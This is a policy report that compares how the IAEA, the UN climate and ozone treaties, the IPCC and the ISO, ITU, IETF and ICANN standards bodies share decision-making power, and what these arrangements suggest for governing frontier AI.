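# How nuclear, climate and technical standards bodies share power, and what advanced AI governance can take from them

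## What is being compared, and how can power be measured?

An international regime is the set of treaties, organisations, rules and habits by which states and others govern one issue. Nuclear technology has had a regime since the 1950s, the ozone layer since the 1980s and the climate since the 1990s. Technical standards, which let equipment from different makers work together, have had international bodies since the nineteenth century. These arrangements give very different powers to governments, companies, scientists and civil society (non-profit groups outside government and business, such as campaigners, unions and consumer bodies). Since 2023, various people have proposed one or another of them as a model for governing artificial intelligence (AI). Klein and Patrick (2024) observed in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* that those who offer such models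 have seldom examined in detail whether they fit.

### Regimes and regime complexes

Political scientists usually start from a more exact definition. Krasner (1982), in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, described a regime as principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures "around which actors' expectations converge" in one area of international relations. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and right conduct, which in the nuclear case might include the belief that more nuclear-armed states make the world more dangerous. Norms are standards of behaviour expressed as rights and obligations, such as the obligation of states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. Rules are specific requirements or prohibitions, such as a requirement that these states declare their nuclear material to inspectors. Procedures are the prevailing ways of making and carrying out collective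 choices, such as the way a governing board votes. Krasner treated new rules and procedures as changes within a regime, and new principles or norms as a change of the regime itself. By this test, the nuclear regime would survive a stricter inspection form but not general acceptance of new nuclear-armed states.

Susan Strange, a contributor to the volume that Krasner edited, thought the concept of a regime was misleading. In her view it hides the interests and power that drive states' behaviour, and the arrangements it describes collapse once bargaining power or perceived national interest shifts. If she was right, comparing voting rules and committee seats misses those underlying causes. Most of the other contributors took a middle position, in which regimes can change what states do when states acting separately would produce a result that is worse for all of them, but not when states care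 only about outdoing one another. Krasner noted that there are few regimes in security, which is closer to that kind of contest than most economic issues are. That makes the nuclear regime something of an exception. On this view, the closer the competition over advanced AI comes to pure rivalry, the less any regime could do about it.

Even where cooperation is beneficial, incentives differ by issue. Suppose each of *n* countries can cut its emissions at a cost *c*, and each country's cut brings a benefit *b* to every country, including itself. If *b* is smaller than *c* but *nb* is larger, each country does best by leaving the cuts to others, although all would be better off if all cut. This is a prisoner's dilemma. By contrast, the more people use a shared plug or data format, the more a newcomer gains by adopting it. Abbott and Snidal (2010), in *Strengthening International Regulation Through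 Transnational New Governance*, used this difference to distinguish regulation from technical standard-setting. A prisoner's dilemma requires monitoring and, if necessary, punishment, whereas a coordination standard is largely self-sustaining once enough firms have adopted it.

Raustiala and Victor (2004), in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, introduced the term "regime complex" for a set of partly overlapping institutions that govern one issue with no agreed hierarchy among them. They studied the ownership of seeds and plant genes, where five international arrangements, including a trade agreement and a biodiversity convention, set rules. Different groups of states had negotiated these arrangements in different places. No rule settled which agreement prevailed when two conflicted, so Raustiala and Victor expected governments to take each dispute to the forum that suited them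 best. Victor and Keohane (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, found the same structure in climate policy and judged that attempts to build a single comprehensive regime were unlikely to succeed. This structure matters for a study of power because an actor that loses in one body may move to another.

### Multi-stakeholder governance and the governance triangle

Multi-stakeholder governance means that at least two kinds of actor take part in governing under agreed procedures. The fullest definition, in Raymond and DeNardis's *Multistakeholderism* (2015), requires two or more classes of actor, a common enterprise on issues that those actors regard as public, and "polyarchic" authority, which procedural rules spread among several holders. The four classes are states, intergovernmental organisations, firms and civil society, which yield eleven possible combinations of two or more.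 Authority is homogeneous when all participants have similar formal powers, like voters with one vote each, and heterogeneous when their powers differ, like those of a parliament and a court. Pairing each combination with each form of authority gives 22 types.

Raymond and DeNardis deliberately left out pure hierarchy because, they argued, an actor that can only obey takes no meaningful part in governance and belongs among the governed. This condition is stricter than everyday usage, which applies the label "multi-stakeholder" to almost any meeting with mixed attendance. *Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance* also criticises this loose usage, arguing that a yes-or-no label has let processes that are not particularly open or participatory be described as multi-stakeholder. For climate and AI, scientists need a class of their own in addition to the four classes,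 because they hold a formal role in climate governance that neither firms nor campaigners share.

Abbott and Snidal's "governance triangle" maps such differences. It has states at one corner, firms at another and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) at the third, and each scheme for regulating business is a point inside it. The larger an actor's share in running the scheme, the closer the point lies to that actor's corner. The triangle is divided into seven zones. Three are for schemes dominated by a single group. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code after the Bhopal disaster, is in the firms' zone. Another three are for schemes that two groups run together, such as the Forest Stewardship Council, run by firms and NGOs, and ISO 14001, an environmental management standard run by states and firms. The middle zone is for schemes that all three groups run, such as the Kimberley Process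 on conflict diamonds.

The triangle covers only voluntary and national schemes that address firms directly, so it leaves out treaties, which bind states and reach firms through national law. It also leaves out purely technical standards. Most of the bodies in the next few paragraphs therefore have no place on it. Its "NGO" corner includes every private actor that the regulation does not target, including investors. Abbott and Snidal acknowledged in a footnote that actors typically play different roles in different parts of a scheme's work and at different stages of its life, which a single point on the triangle averages together.

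### The bodies

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects its use. Its inspections and accounting, known as safeguards, aim to detect nuclear material that a state has diverted to weapons. The agency's Statute took effect on 29 July 1957. The agency had 180 member states in November 2024, according to the IAEA's *List of Member States*, and 181 in December 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) dates from 1968 and took effect in 1970. *Iran may withdraw from Treaty on Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), from the news agency Report, summarises the treaty's aims as keeping further states from acquiring nuclear arms, encouraging the nuclear powers to disarm and recognising a right to peaceful nuclear energy. Almost every state has joined the treaty,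 but India, Israel and Pakistan never did, although all three have belonged to the IAEA since 1957.

The parent treaty in climate policy is the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), whose purpose is to prevent dangerous human interference with the climate. Nearly every state has joined it. Governments adopted the Paris Agreement under the convention in 2015, and all but a handful of states are parties. Each party sets its own emissions targets and reports on them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988, assesses published climate research. Its members are governments, and scientists write its reports.

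The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and every member state of the United Nations has ratified it. It is legally separate from the UNFCCC, but it is the agreement most closely related to the climate regime. It also limits emissions by treaty based on scientific assessments, and many of the chemicals it controls warm the planet. Klein and Patrick count it as part of the regime complex for climate change.

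No single body sets technical standards. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), founded in 1906, covers electrical and electronic equipment, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), founded in 1947, covers most other fields. Both publish voluntary standards, and their members are national standards bodies, some public and some private. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) began as a telegraph union in 1865 and is now the UN agency for telecommunications. More than 190 states belong to it, and companies and universities can join its technical work.

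Two younger organisations handle much of the internet's technical coordination. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which first met in 1986, writes protocols that computers use to exchange data. It has no formal membership; engineers take part as individuals. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit founded in 1998, coordinates domain names and addresses so that each is unique. Volunteers, companies and governments all have places in its structure, but it has no member states.

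### Five powers

Because one actor can be strong in one task and absent from the next, a comparison has to go task by task. Abbott and Snidal listed the functions of regulation as making rules, promoting and implementing them, monitoring, judging compliance and imposing sanctions. Five powers cover similar ground and suit treaties and standards bodies better:

- Deciding: adopting or blocking a collective choice, whether by vote or by consensus, which means that no participant formally objects.
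- Supplying evidence: producing or holding the facts on which others decide.
- Writing rules: drafting the text, which is often the work of different people from those who approve it.
- Checking compliance: demanding records, entering sites, testing products and judging the results.
- Granting or withholding benefits: controlling the money, technology, certificates or market access that make it worth an actor's while to comply.

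This report lists evidence separately because whoever holds it can shape a decision without voting. It lists benefits where Abbott and Snidal listed sanctions because an international body can often withhold something valuable more easily than it can punish a state.

Having a seat in the room is different from holding any of the five powers. Imagine a conference that is drafting limits on a dangerous ability of AI models. A campaign group attends as an observer and speaks for two hours. It may persuade someone, but it holds none of the five powers, and it has no right to object when the chair asks for objections. A company that sent nobody controls the evidence, because it has run the only tests that show whether any model has the ability. The delegates are waiting for its data, and it chooses what to send.

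The company in this example is realistic. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), or UN AI Panel, is a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly in February 2026. In its *Preliminary Report*, the panel looked at who tests the most capable models. It found that some laws require disclosure, but government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The companies being evaluated also design most of the evaluation methods.

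Internet governance offers the opposite case, in which people had seats but lacked power. After a UN summit in 2003, Secretary-General Kofi Annan set up a working group of 40 to define internet governance. Raymond and DeNardis report that most of its members were senior government officials, that it had little input from the firms that supplied the network, and that no one represented the leading standards bodies. The United States, whose Commerce Department then held the contract with ICANN, chose not to take part. The group produced a definition that assigned governments a role, but the Commerce Department kept the contract.

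### Where advanced AI is made

Private companies develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and almost all of those companies are American or Chinese. The UN AI Panel reports that in 2025 institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, those in China 35 and those in the rest of the world 13, so the two countries accounted for about 88% of the total. Private firms produced 91% of the models. The panel also reports that 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers that year was in the United States, 15% in China and 10% elsewhere.

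These numbers are less precise than they look. "Notable" is a wider category than "frontier", so the first set probably understates the concentration at the very top. The computing figures cover only clusters that researchers know of, and they record where the machines are, which may not be where their owners or users are. These limitations probably don't change the general picture.

The supply chain is also concentrated, though not always in the same countries. At several steps, one company has 80% or more of the world market: ASML in Europe for the most advanced chip-printing machines, TSMC in East Asia for making the leading chips, and Nvidia in the United States for designing AI chips. A government with authority over one of these firms can withhold something every developer needs, even if no frontier model is developed in its territory. Most governments have no such power. The UN AI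 Panel cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance.

Frontier AI already has a distribution of power, before any international body exists to alter it. Developers hold most of the evidence, set their own thresholds for releasing a model, largely check themselves against those thresholds, and decide who gets access. Two rival governments hold most of the formal authority over them.

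### The test for borrowing

Judging whether AI governance could borrow a feature of another regime means identifying the condition that made the feature work, then asking whether AI meets it. Similarity between the technologies is weak evidence. Nuclear inspectors can do their job partly because nuclear material is physical and they can measure it. The danger that nuclear energy shares with AI does not explain their ability to inspect. Large clusters of AI chips are also physical and measurable to some degree. A finished model is not, because it is a file, and once its developer has released it for download, others can copy and run it out of the developer's sight.

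The answer can also differ within AI. Many technical standards spread without inspectors because a firm that ignores them ends up with products that don't work with anyone else's. A common format for connecting AI systems to other software meets that condition, so companies have their own reasons to adopt one. But a developer that skips a costly safety test still has a working product and may reach the market sooner, which is the prisoner's dilemma again. A voluntary standard for such tests would therefore need other support, such as a law or a requirement from buyers or insurers. Governments might be able to create some of the missing conditions. They cannot make a model as hard to copy as uranium is to enrich, but they could oblige developers to hand over their test results.

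## Who has a vote, and who can block a decision?

Before governments could require AI developers everywhere to hand over test results, they would have to agree on the requirement somewhere, and existing bodies reach agreement in different ways. A body that can adopt a text over a member's objection may still be unable to bind that member to it. Treaties normally bind only the states that consent to them, but some require each state to accept, on joining, that certain later majority decisions will bind it even if it votes against them.

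### The IAEA Board of Governors

The IAEA has a General Conference, where every member has one vote, and a smaller Board of Governors, which makes most decisions. Under Article VI of the IAEA Statute, the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", plus the most advanced member from any of eight areas of the world that has no state among the ten. In practice this produces 13 designated seats.

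The General Conference elects the other 22 members. Latin America has five of these seats, Africa and Western Europe have four each, and Eastern Europe has three. The Middle East and South Asia share two, South East Asia and the Pacific share one, and the Far East has one. The last two seats move between areas. Elected members serve for two years and cannot stand for the following term. Designated members serve for one year, but the Board can designate them for consecutive terms without limit.

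The Statute has no measure of "most advanced", and the states that benefit from the phrase help decide which states qualify. Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, traces the argument over this arrangement to the drafting talks of 1956. Belgium, then one of the main producers of nuclear raw material, argued that producers had a right to seats because the agency could not exist without them. Egypt wanted any state that claimed nuclear superiority to prove it. India warned that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board and create a "colonial situation". The advanced states got their reserved seats, and since 2015 Iran has made much the same complaint as India.

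Each state on the Board has one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority of those present and voting, while the budget needs two-thirds. If all 35 members vote, the 13 designated states can block a budget, which needs 24 votes, but they need at least five others to pass an ordinary decision. Abstentions reduce the number of votes needed. In June 2011, the votes of 17 of the 35 members were enough to report Syria to the UN Security Council over a suspected secret reactor, with 6 against and 11 abstaining.

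Most of the agency's members are not on the Board at any given time. Through the General Conference they elect governors, make recommendations, and approve the budget or send it back, but they do not run the agency. Mayhew found that twelve of them cannot stand for election because they belong to no area group. The groups choose their own members and usually agree among themselves whose turn it is for a seat. Kazakhstan tried for three decades to join a group. The Far East group admitted it after Kazakhstan announced, just before the 2025 General Conference, that it would compete for a seat the Philippines expected to take.

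Changing the Board's composition is harder than winning a vote on the Board. An amendment to the Statute needs two-thirds of the votes cast in the General Conference, and then formal acceptance by two-thirds of all members. It then binds every member, including those that opposed it, although an unwilling state may withdraw from the agency. In 1999 the conference approved an enlargement to 43 seats. By 2025, according to Mayhew, 68 states had accepted it. It needed 120, up from 96 in 2007, because more states had joined the agency. The amendment also cannot take effect until 90% of those voting in both the Board and the conference approve a list that assigns every member to an area, which they have not yet done.

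The Board's most serious decision is a finding that a state has broken its safeguards obligations. Under Article XII, inspectors report a breach to the agency's Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to fix the breach and reports it to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. It can also cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind all UN members. This requires nine of its 15 votes, with none of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States voting against. These five states have no veto on the IAEA Board, but any of them can block sanctions in the Security Council. Russia and China voted against the Board's 2011 resolution on Syria, and the Security Council took no action on it.

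### Why the climate talks run on consensus

The UNFCCC has no agreed way of deciding matters of substance. The convention required its Conference of the Parties (COP), the annual meeting of its members, to adopt rules of procedure by consensus, a task for the first COP in Berlin in 1995. The UNFCCC's *Adoption of the Rules of Procedure* (1996) shows draft Rule 42, on voting, in square brackets, which diplomats use for text they have not agreed. Under Alternative A, parties would seek consensus and, if all efforts failed, decide by a two-thirds majority, with some exceptions. Under Alternative B, everything of substance except finance would need consensus.

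A last-resort vote in the UN climate talks would have been normal, since the UN General Assembly, the Security Council and several environmental treaties all allow votes in at least some circumstances (Grist). *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* (Depledge, 2024) traces the lack of one to oil exporters, chiefly Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. They expected the Berlin meeting to launch talks on a protocol with binding emission limits, and wanted to be able to block it. American lobbyists with links to fossil fuel and car companies advised them, passing notes to their delegations during meetings until the chair barred anyone without a government badge from the floor.

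The parties also disagreed about how to make decisions on money. Donor countries, especially the United States and France, wanted consensus, whereas developing countries wanted a vote. A compromise that required separate majorities of donors and recipients failed because the United States and some European countries rejected it. The oil exporters then proposed a three-quarters majority for everything, including finance, which donors could never accept because recipients would always outvote them. The parties gave up and applied the draft rules without Rule 42, as they still do today. The UNFCCC secretariat's guide for meeting chairs refers to the "draft rules of procedure being applied".

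Without a voting rule, the parties therefore decide by consensus. They have never defined the term, but they follow the usual UN practice, in which the chair ends a debate by looking around the room, announcing that there are no objections and bringing down the gavel. This gives the chair some discretion to decide whether a raised hand counts as an objection.

Chairs have used that discretion in different ways. In Copenhagen in 2009, six countries opposed the Copenhagen Accord and the conference did not adopt it. A year later in Cancún, the Mexican president of the conference, Patricia Espinosa, overruled Bolivia and declared that "consensus does not mean unanimity". In Doha in 2012, the Qatari president of the conference, Abdullah al-Attiyah, ignored Russia's request to speak, which Belarus and Ukraine supported, and declared adopted an amendment extending the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier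 climate treaty. But in Katowice in 2018, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States refused to "welcome" an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming, and the text was not adopted.

Three countries failed to stop a decision in Doha and three succeeded in Katowice, so the number of objectors does not explain the results. Depledge finds no consistent line between objections that block a decision and those that don't, and asks whether it matters which countries object. It probably does. Overruling a state can also disrupt later work. Russia responded to the Doha decision by demanding a review of how the convention takes decisions, and the resulting fight over the agenda kept one of the convention's permanent bodies from working for a whole session in 2013.

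Parties to the UN climate convention can vote on a few things. A simple majority can overturn a chair's ruling on a point of order, and three-quarters of the parties can amend the convention itself. In 2011 Papua New Guinea and Mexico tried to use the amendment clause to introduce a voting rule without consensus. But each government would have had to ratify the change, so the voting rule might have bound some parties and not others. The proposal never gained enough support, and the parties have not discussed it since 2018.

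### The collapse at COP31

COP30 also left Rule 42 unadopted, and the question of voting became urgent at COP31, in Antalya in November 2026. The Turkish and Australian presidencies proposed two political decisions, together called the Antalya Pact, which did not mention fossil fuels. According to the Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026), the European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others objected, so the conference adopted neither decision. It still adopted decisions on separate agenda items, because a failure of consensus blocks only the text in dispute.

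*The Pacific COP that wasn't* (Goodfellow, 2026) quotes a letter in which Panama had warned the presidencies that it would object to any decision that failed to reform the rules. Panama wanted a path towards simple-majority votes when consensus proved impossible. But Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who led the negotiations, pointed out that "you also need consensus to change consensus" (National Herald, *COP31 deadlock renews calls to reform UN climate summit decision-making*). The agenda had a standing item on how the convention takes decisions, but parties could not agree on that either, and it moved automatically to the next conference (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026, *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*).

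Simon Stiell, who heads the convention's secretariat, defended consensus in Antalya by pointing to the Paris Agreement, but he also called for outside advice on possible reforms. On 3 December, in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*, Stiell (2026) announced changes concerning continuity between conferences and the secretariat's advice to presidencies. These changes do not affect voting, although he offered to support further changes that the parties agree on.

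A vote might not have given Panama what it wanted, because the pact, which did not mention fossil fuels, might well have passed. Exame's *União Europeia diz não, e COP31 fica sem acordo político* (2026) says the pact was rejected by the EU, Panama, Norway, a six-country group that includes Switzerland and Mexico, and island and coastal states such as the Marshall Islands, Vanuatu and Belize. Counting the EU as 27 votes, those named make 38. If 196 parties had voted, defeating the text would have taken 66 votes against under a two-thirds rule, or 98 under a simple majority. The United Kingdom, Japan and the group of least developed countries said only that there was no consensus. But the African Group, to which most of the least developed countries belong, accepted the text, as did the Arab Group, China and India.

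This is only a rough calculation, because negotiators who expected a vote would have written a different text. It is also unclear who would have won a separate vote on fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung, who write for an advocacy network critical of the EU and rely on unnamed sources, report that the EU claimed 130 countries supported a plan to move away from fossil fuels. They count more than 100 developing countries on the other side. The two numbers add up to more than the 196 parties, so they cannot both be right.

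The size of the majority would also matter. Climate Home News' *To reform climate COPs, we should start with the voting rules* suggests requiring seven-eighths of all countries, or separate majorities of developed and developing countries. The Antalya Pact would have failed under either rule, because 25 votes are enough to block a seven-eighths majority, and the EU's 27 members make up more than half of the roughly 40 countries that the convention lists as industrialised. A single state could no longer block a decision under these rules, but a large bloc still could.

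### Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

The ozone treaty already uses separate majorities. Article 2(9) lets the parties "adjust" the limits on chemicals that the treaty covers, for example by bringing forward a phase-out date. The parties work from scientific and technical assessments, and the treaty's secretariat must send them any proposal at least six months before the meeting. They try for consensus. If that fails, they can vote, and the adjustment then needs three majorities at once:

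- two-thirds of all parties present and voting;
- a majority of the developing countries that vote;
- a majority of the other countries that vote.

Suppose 140 developing and 50 industrialised countries vote. If every developing country and 20 of the industrialised ones vote for a proposal, it has 160 of 190 votes, or 84%. It still fails, because it needs votes from 26 industrialised countries.

An adopted adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it. It normally takes effect six months after the UN, as the treaty's depositary, notifies governments. No parliament has to ratify it, because states gave their consent when they joined. A party that objects can leave the treaty with a year's notice. In practice, the parties have made every adjustment by consensus. The option of a vote probably still affects negotiations, since a lone objector knows that the others could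 go ahead without it.

This power covers only chemicals already on the protocol's lists. To add a new group of chemicals, the parties must amend the protocol, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. They did this in 2016 with the Kigali Amendment, which added hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that warm the climate.

Under the original 1987 text, an adjustment needed a two-thirds majority of parties that together accounted for at least half of total consumption of the controlled chemicals, so the biggest users could block a change even if few other countries agreed with them. In 1990, when the parties were trying to bring in large developing countries, an amendment agreed in London replaced the consumption test with the separate majorities.

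### Ballots and rough consensus in technical bodies

ISO and IEC share a rulebook, the ISO/IEC Directives. Each country has one national standards body and one vote. National bodies that commit themselves to active work on a committee are its participating members, but other national bodies may also vote on a final draft. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Writing *P* for votes of participating members and *T* for all votes, with abstentions left out:

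*P*(for) ÷ [*P*(for) + *P*(against)] ≥ 2/3

*T*(against) ÷ [*T*(for) + *T*(against)] ≤ 1/4

If 30 participating members vote on a draft, 21 for and 9 against, the draft fails. Its 70% support meets the two-thirds requirement, but the 30% opposition exceeds the limit of a quarter. When only participating members vote, the limit on opposition is always the stricter test because it amounts to requiring 75% support, so eight votes against out of 30 are enough to block a draft.

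The two-thirds test matters when other national bodies also vote. Suppose participating members vote 13 to 7 in favour of a draft, and ten other bodies all vote for it. Only 7 of the 30 votes (23%) are against, but the draft fails because only 65% of participating members support it. Countries that do not work on a committee therefore cannot push a standard through against a large minority of those that do.

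A vote against counts only if it comes with technical reasons. If two of the nine opponents in the 21–9 ballot had given none, the result would have been 21–7, with exactly 25% opposed, and the draft would have passed.

The ITU is a treaty organisation in which each member state has one vote. The companies and universities in its technical groups have no vote at its treaty conferences. The groups seldom vote on the recommendations they write. For a recommendation with regulatory or policy implications, the traditional procedure requires that no member state at the meeting oppose it, so one government can block it. At a treaty conference, a majority can adopt a text over objections but cannot bind states that reject it. When a conference in Dubai adopted new telecommunications regulations in 2012, 89 states signed them and 55 did not, including the United States, which did not become bound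 by them.

IETF working groups decide by "rough consensus" rather than by vote. The group's chair judges whether there is consensus from discussion on a mailing list and in meetings, where people sometimes hum to show what they prefer. Pete Resnick explained in 2014 guidance for the IETF that participants must address every technical objection but need not accommodate all of them. A large majority is therefore not enough if it has ignored a serious flaw, and five people with a sound answer could prevail over a hundred who merely repeat an objection. Someone who thinks the chair judged wrongly can appeal to the IETF's leadership. Government officials may take part, but they have the same standing as any other participant.

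Governments choose none of the 16 voting directors on ICANN's board. They sit on a Governmental Advisory Committee, which sends one non-voting representative to the board. If no government on the committee formally objects to a piece of its advice, the board can reject that advice only with the votes of at least 60% of the directors (ten of the 16), and must then look for a solution that both the board and the committee can accept. A single government's objection removes this protection. Even when no government objects, the committee cannot compel ICANN to follow its advice.

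### One proposal under every rule

Suppose that every state except the United States supports a duty to report serious AI incidents to an international body, such as a case in which a model helps an attacker shut down a power grid. Suppose also that the United States takes part in each organisation, and that the organisation's mandate extends to AI. The outcomes would be these:

| Rule | Can the others adopt the duty? | Does it bind the United States? |
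|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board decision | Yes, by 34 votes to 1 | No, a Board vote cannot create a new treaty duty |
| Amendment to the IAEA Statute | Yes, if two-thirds of members also accept it | Yes, unless it withdraws |
| UNFCCC decision | No, unless the chair overrules the objection | Usually not, even if the chair does so |
| Amendment to the UNFCCC | Yes, by three-quarters of those voting | Only if it ratifies |
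| Montreal adjustment | Only if the treaty already contains a reporting duty to tighten | Yes, unless it withdraws |
| ISO/IEC ballot | Yes, as a standard for how to report | No, the standard is voluntary |
| ITU treaty conference | Yes, by majority | Only if it consents |
| IETF rough consensus | Only a technical format for reports, if engineers agree | No |
| ICANN advice | No, governments can only advise | No |

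In five of the nine rows, the other countries could adopt some version of the duty over American opposition. Only the Statute amendment and the Montreal adjustment would bind the United States against its vote, and both depend on consent it gave when it joined. The nuclear regime's own duty to report accidents comes instead from a separate convention on early notification. States negotiated it after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, and it binds those that joined.

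An adjustment clause like the Montreal Protocol's would work for a later change but not for a first agreement. If an AI treaty already gave governments 30 days to report an incident, the clause would let the parties cut that to three days over American opposition, but it could not create the duty to report. Under the 1987 version of the clause, the United States could block even the shorter deadline if the treaty weighted votes by computing power instead of chemical consumption. The states in favour would need half of the computing power, and by the UN AI Panel's figures, all states other than the United States together have only 25% of the computing power in the largest known AI supercomputers.

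The climate route depends on the chair, who could overrule the United States as Espinosa overruled Bolivia, but would have to expect more retaliation than Bolivia could manage. Even a reporting duty that bound the United States would be hard to enforce through the nuclear route. A majority of the Board could report a breach to the Security Council, but the United States could veto any sanctions there.

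If the United States refused to accept a reporting duty, the other states could still set up a reporting system among themselves. It would lack reports from the country that produces the most notable AI models, though other governments could report incidents that American companies' models caused abroad. Or the other states could weaken the duty until the United States stopped objecting. A majority rule would let them choose between these options, but under consensus they would have to weaken the duty to get any text at all.

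## How much say do scientists have?

Governments depend on others for the facts, whatever voting rule they use. Climate negotiators get most of their facts from the IPCC, where governments have the final say at some stages of a report and scientists at others.

### How the IPCC produces a report

Under the procedures that the IPCC (2013) last amended at a session in Batumi, Georgia, a report goes through six stages:

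1. Experts draft an outline at a scoping meeting. Governments then decide whether to have the report at all, and agree its scope, outline, schedule and budget.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. A bureau of scientists, whom governments elect, makes the selection and may add people whom nobody nominated.
3. The authors write a first draft, mainly from published research. They must describe conflicting views that have significant scientific support.
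4. Outside experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks. Governments and experts then review a second draft for at least eight weeks, and each government sends a single set of comments.
5. The scientists who co-chair the working group draft a summary for policymakers. Governments comment on it in writing, then meet to approve it line by line.
6. Governments "accept" the chapters. This means that they regard the chapters as comprehensive, objective and balanced, but have not agreed to each line. The lead authors remain responsible for the content.

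The chapters of one report can run to thousands of pages, so governments could hardly negotiate them in detail. But even after governments have accepted a chapter, the rules let its authors change it to make it consistent with the summary, provided they list the changes in writing. A government that wins an argument over the summary may therefore cause a change in the chapters.

### Inside an approval session

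An approval session usually lasts about five days. Hughes (2024) describes the process in *The Politics of Approval*, partly from watching two of the sessions for the sixth assessment. Delegates often receive the final draft only a day before the session opens, and sometimes only an hour. The co-chairs run the meeting from a podium, next to the scientists who wrote the passage under discussion. A delegate who wants different wording has to argue from the underlying report or the rules of procedure, and those scientists judge whether the new wording still matches the science.

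This check works better against false statements than against vague ones. If the evidence supports "most", it also supports "some", so the authors can argue that the weaker word is misleading but not that it is wrong. Hughes found that sentences sometimes become vaguer or disappear even when the authors are present.

At the 2014 Berlin meeting where governments approved the summary on cutting emissions, delegations argued over how to group countries, because the grouping affects who is expected to cut. Industrialised countries wanted the text to stress present and future emissions, while developing countries wanted it to stress past ones. Governments deleted graphs that sorted countries by income, but the material stayed in the full report.

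Governments had similar arguments in 2023, when they approved the sixth assessment's final report at a meeting that ran two days late. Quartz's *The world's top climate negotiators can't end a meeting* reports that Saudi Arabia resisted a Finnish proposal to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. China tried to cut the finding that carbon emissions must fall by two-thirds in 12 years to keep warming to 1.5°C, but did not object to the same numbers in a chart.

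Scientists from rich countries write most of the text, and other governments can challenge their framing during approval, so a government that asks for a change is not always trying to weaken the science. According to Hughes, 14 countries supplied 60% of the authors who drafted the summaries of the fifth and sixth assessments, and the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom alone supplied 34%. But a government needs experts to prepare a challenge. In an IPCC survey, 6 of 19 developing and transition countries (32%) had not reviewed any of the reports from two earlier assessments, compared with 12.5% of developed countries. The sample was small, and Hughes thinks the true share of developing countries that reviewed none is probably much higher.

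This bargaining gives the summary the consent of every government in the room. Reuters' *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) attributes the weight of IPCC reports to this approval and to the hundreds of experts who write them.

A government that approves a text is not obliged to endorse its findings or act on them. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming. The United States said at the time that it did not endorse the findings, and two months later it helped block text at the Katowice climate talks that would have welcomed the report. Still, governments that have agreed to each sentence will find it hard to dispute them later. The report also made 1.5°C a normal subject of research and negotiation, though few scientists had studied it before the Paris Agreement.

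The unapproved chapters can also influence negotiations. A box in a chapter of the 2007 assessment set out how industrialised and developing countries might share emission cuts. It shaped the talks in Bali that year, according to research that Hughes cites, although governments eventually rejected its approach.

### The dispute over the seventh assessment

Governments can also affect the evidence by controlling when it appears. The seventh assessment began in July 2023. Almost three and a half years later, governments still have not agreed when to publish its three main reports, on the physical science, the impacts of climate change and ways to cut emissions. In the six earlier cycles, they took between seven months and just under two years to decide, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the timetable dispute. Robert Vautard, a French scientist who co-chairs the working group on physical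 science, told Reuters that governments typically settle it in minutes.

Countries disagree about whether all three IPCC reports should be finished in time for the second "global stocktake", the Paris Agreement's five-yearly review of collective progress, which ends at COP33 in November 2028. Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026) reports that many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want this. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya are among those that want more time.

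A meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 narrowed the choice to four timetables. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026), written for a network sympathetic to the side that favours a slower timetable, sets them out. All four would have the physical science report ready by May 2028. The report on cutting emissions would follow in September or October 2028 under two of them, and in February or July 2029 under the other two. These dates differ by ten months at most, but a report that misses this stocktake would have to wait about five years for the next.

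Countries that favor a slower schedule argue that researchers in poorer countries need more time to publish their work, and that IPCC authors are unpaid and have other jobs. They also say that overlapping reviews would burden governments that have few experts. Russia's economy ministry told Reuters that matching the schedule to UN talks could threaten the IPCC's independence. Supporters of the earlier dates reply that major oil producers are among the most vocal supporters of delay. Kari de Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", but that some of the points about inclusion are legitimate.

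She is probably right on both counts. The survey of government reviews suggests that the burden on small administrations is real. But the least developed countries, which have the fewest resources for reviewing, want the earlier dates. The chair of their negotiating group, Adao Soares Barbosa, called the delay a betrayal of vulnerable developing countries (quoted in Down To Earth, *IPCC fails to agree on climate science report timeline for sixth time*, 2026).

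The scientists have had little success persuading the governments. The co-chairs proposed a timetable, then a compromise with longer reviews, but neither won consensus. After a session in Lima in 2025, delegates worried that governments were micromanaging the IPCC's bureau, according to *IPCC-63 Reveals Entrenched Positions on AR7 Workplan* by IISD, a Canadian research institute that reports on the talks.

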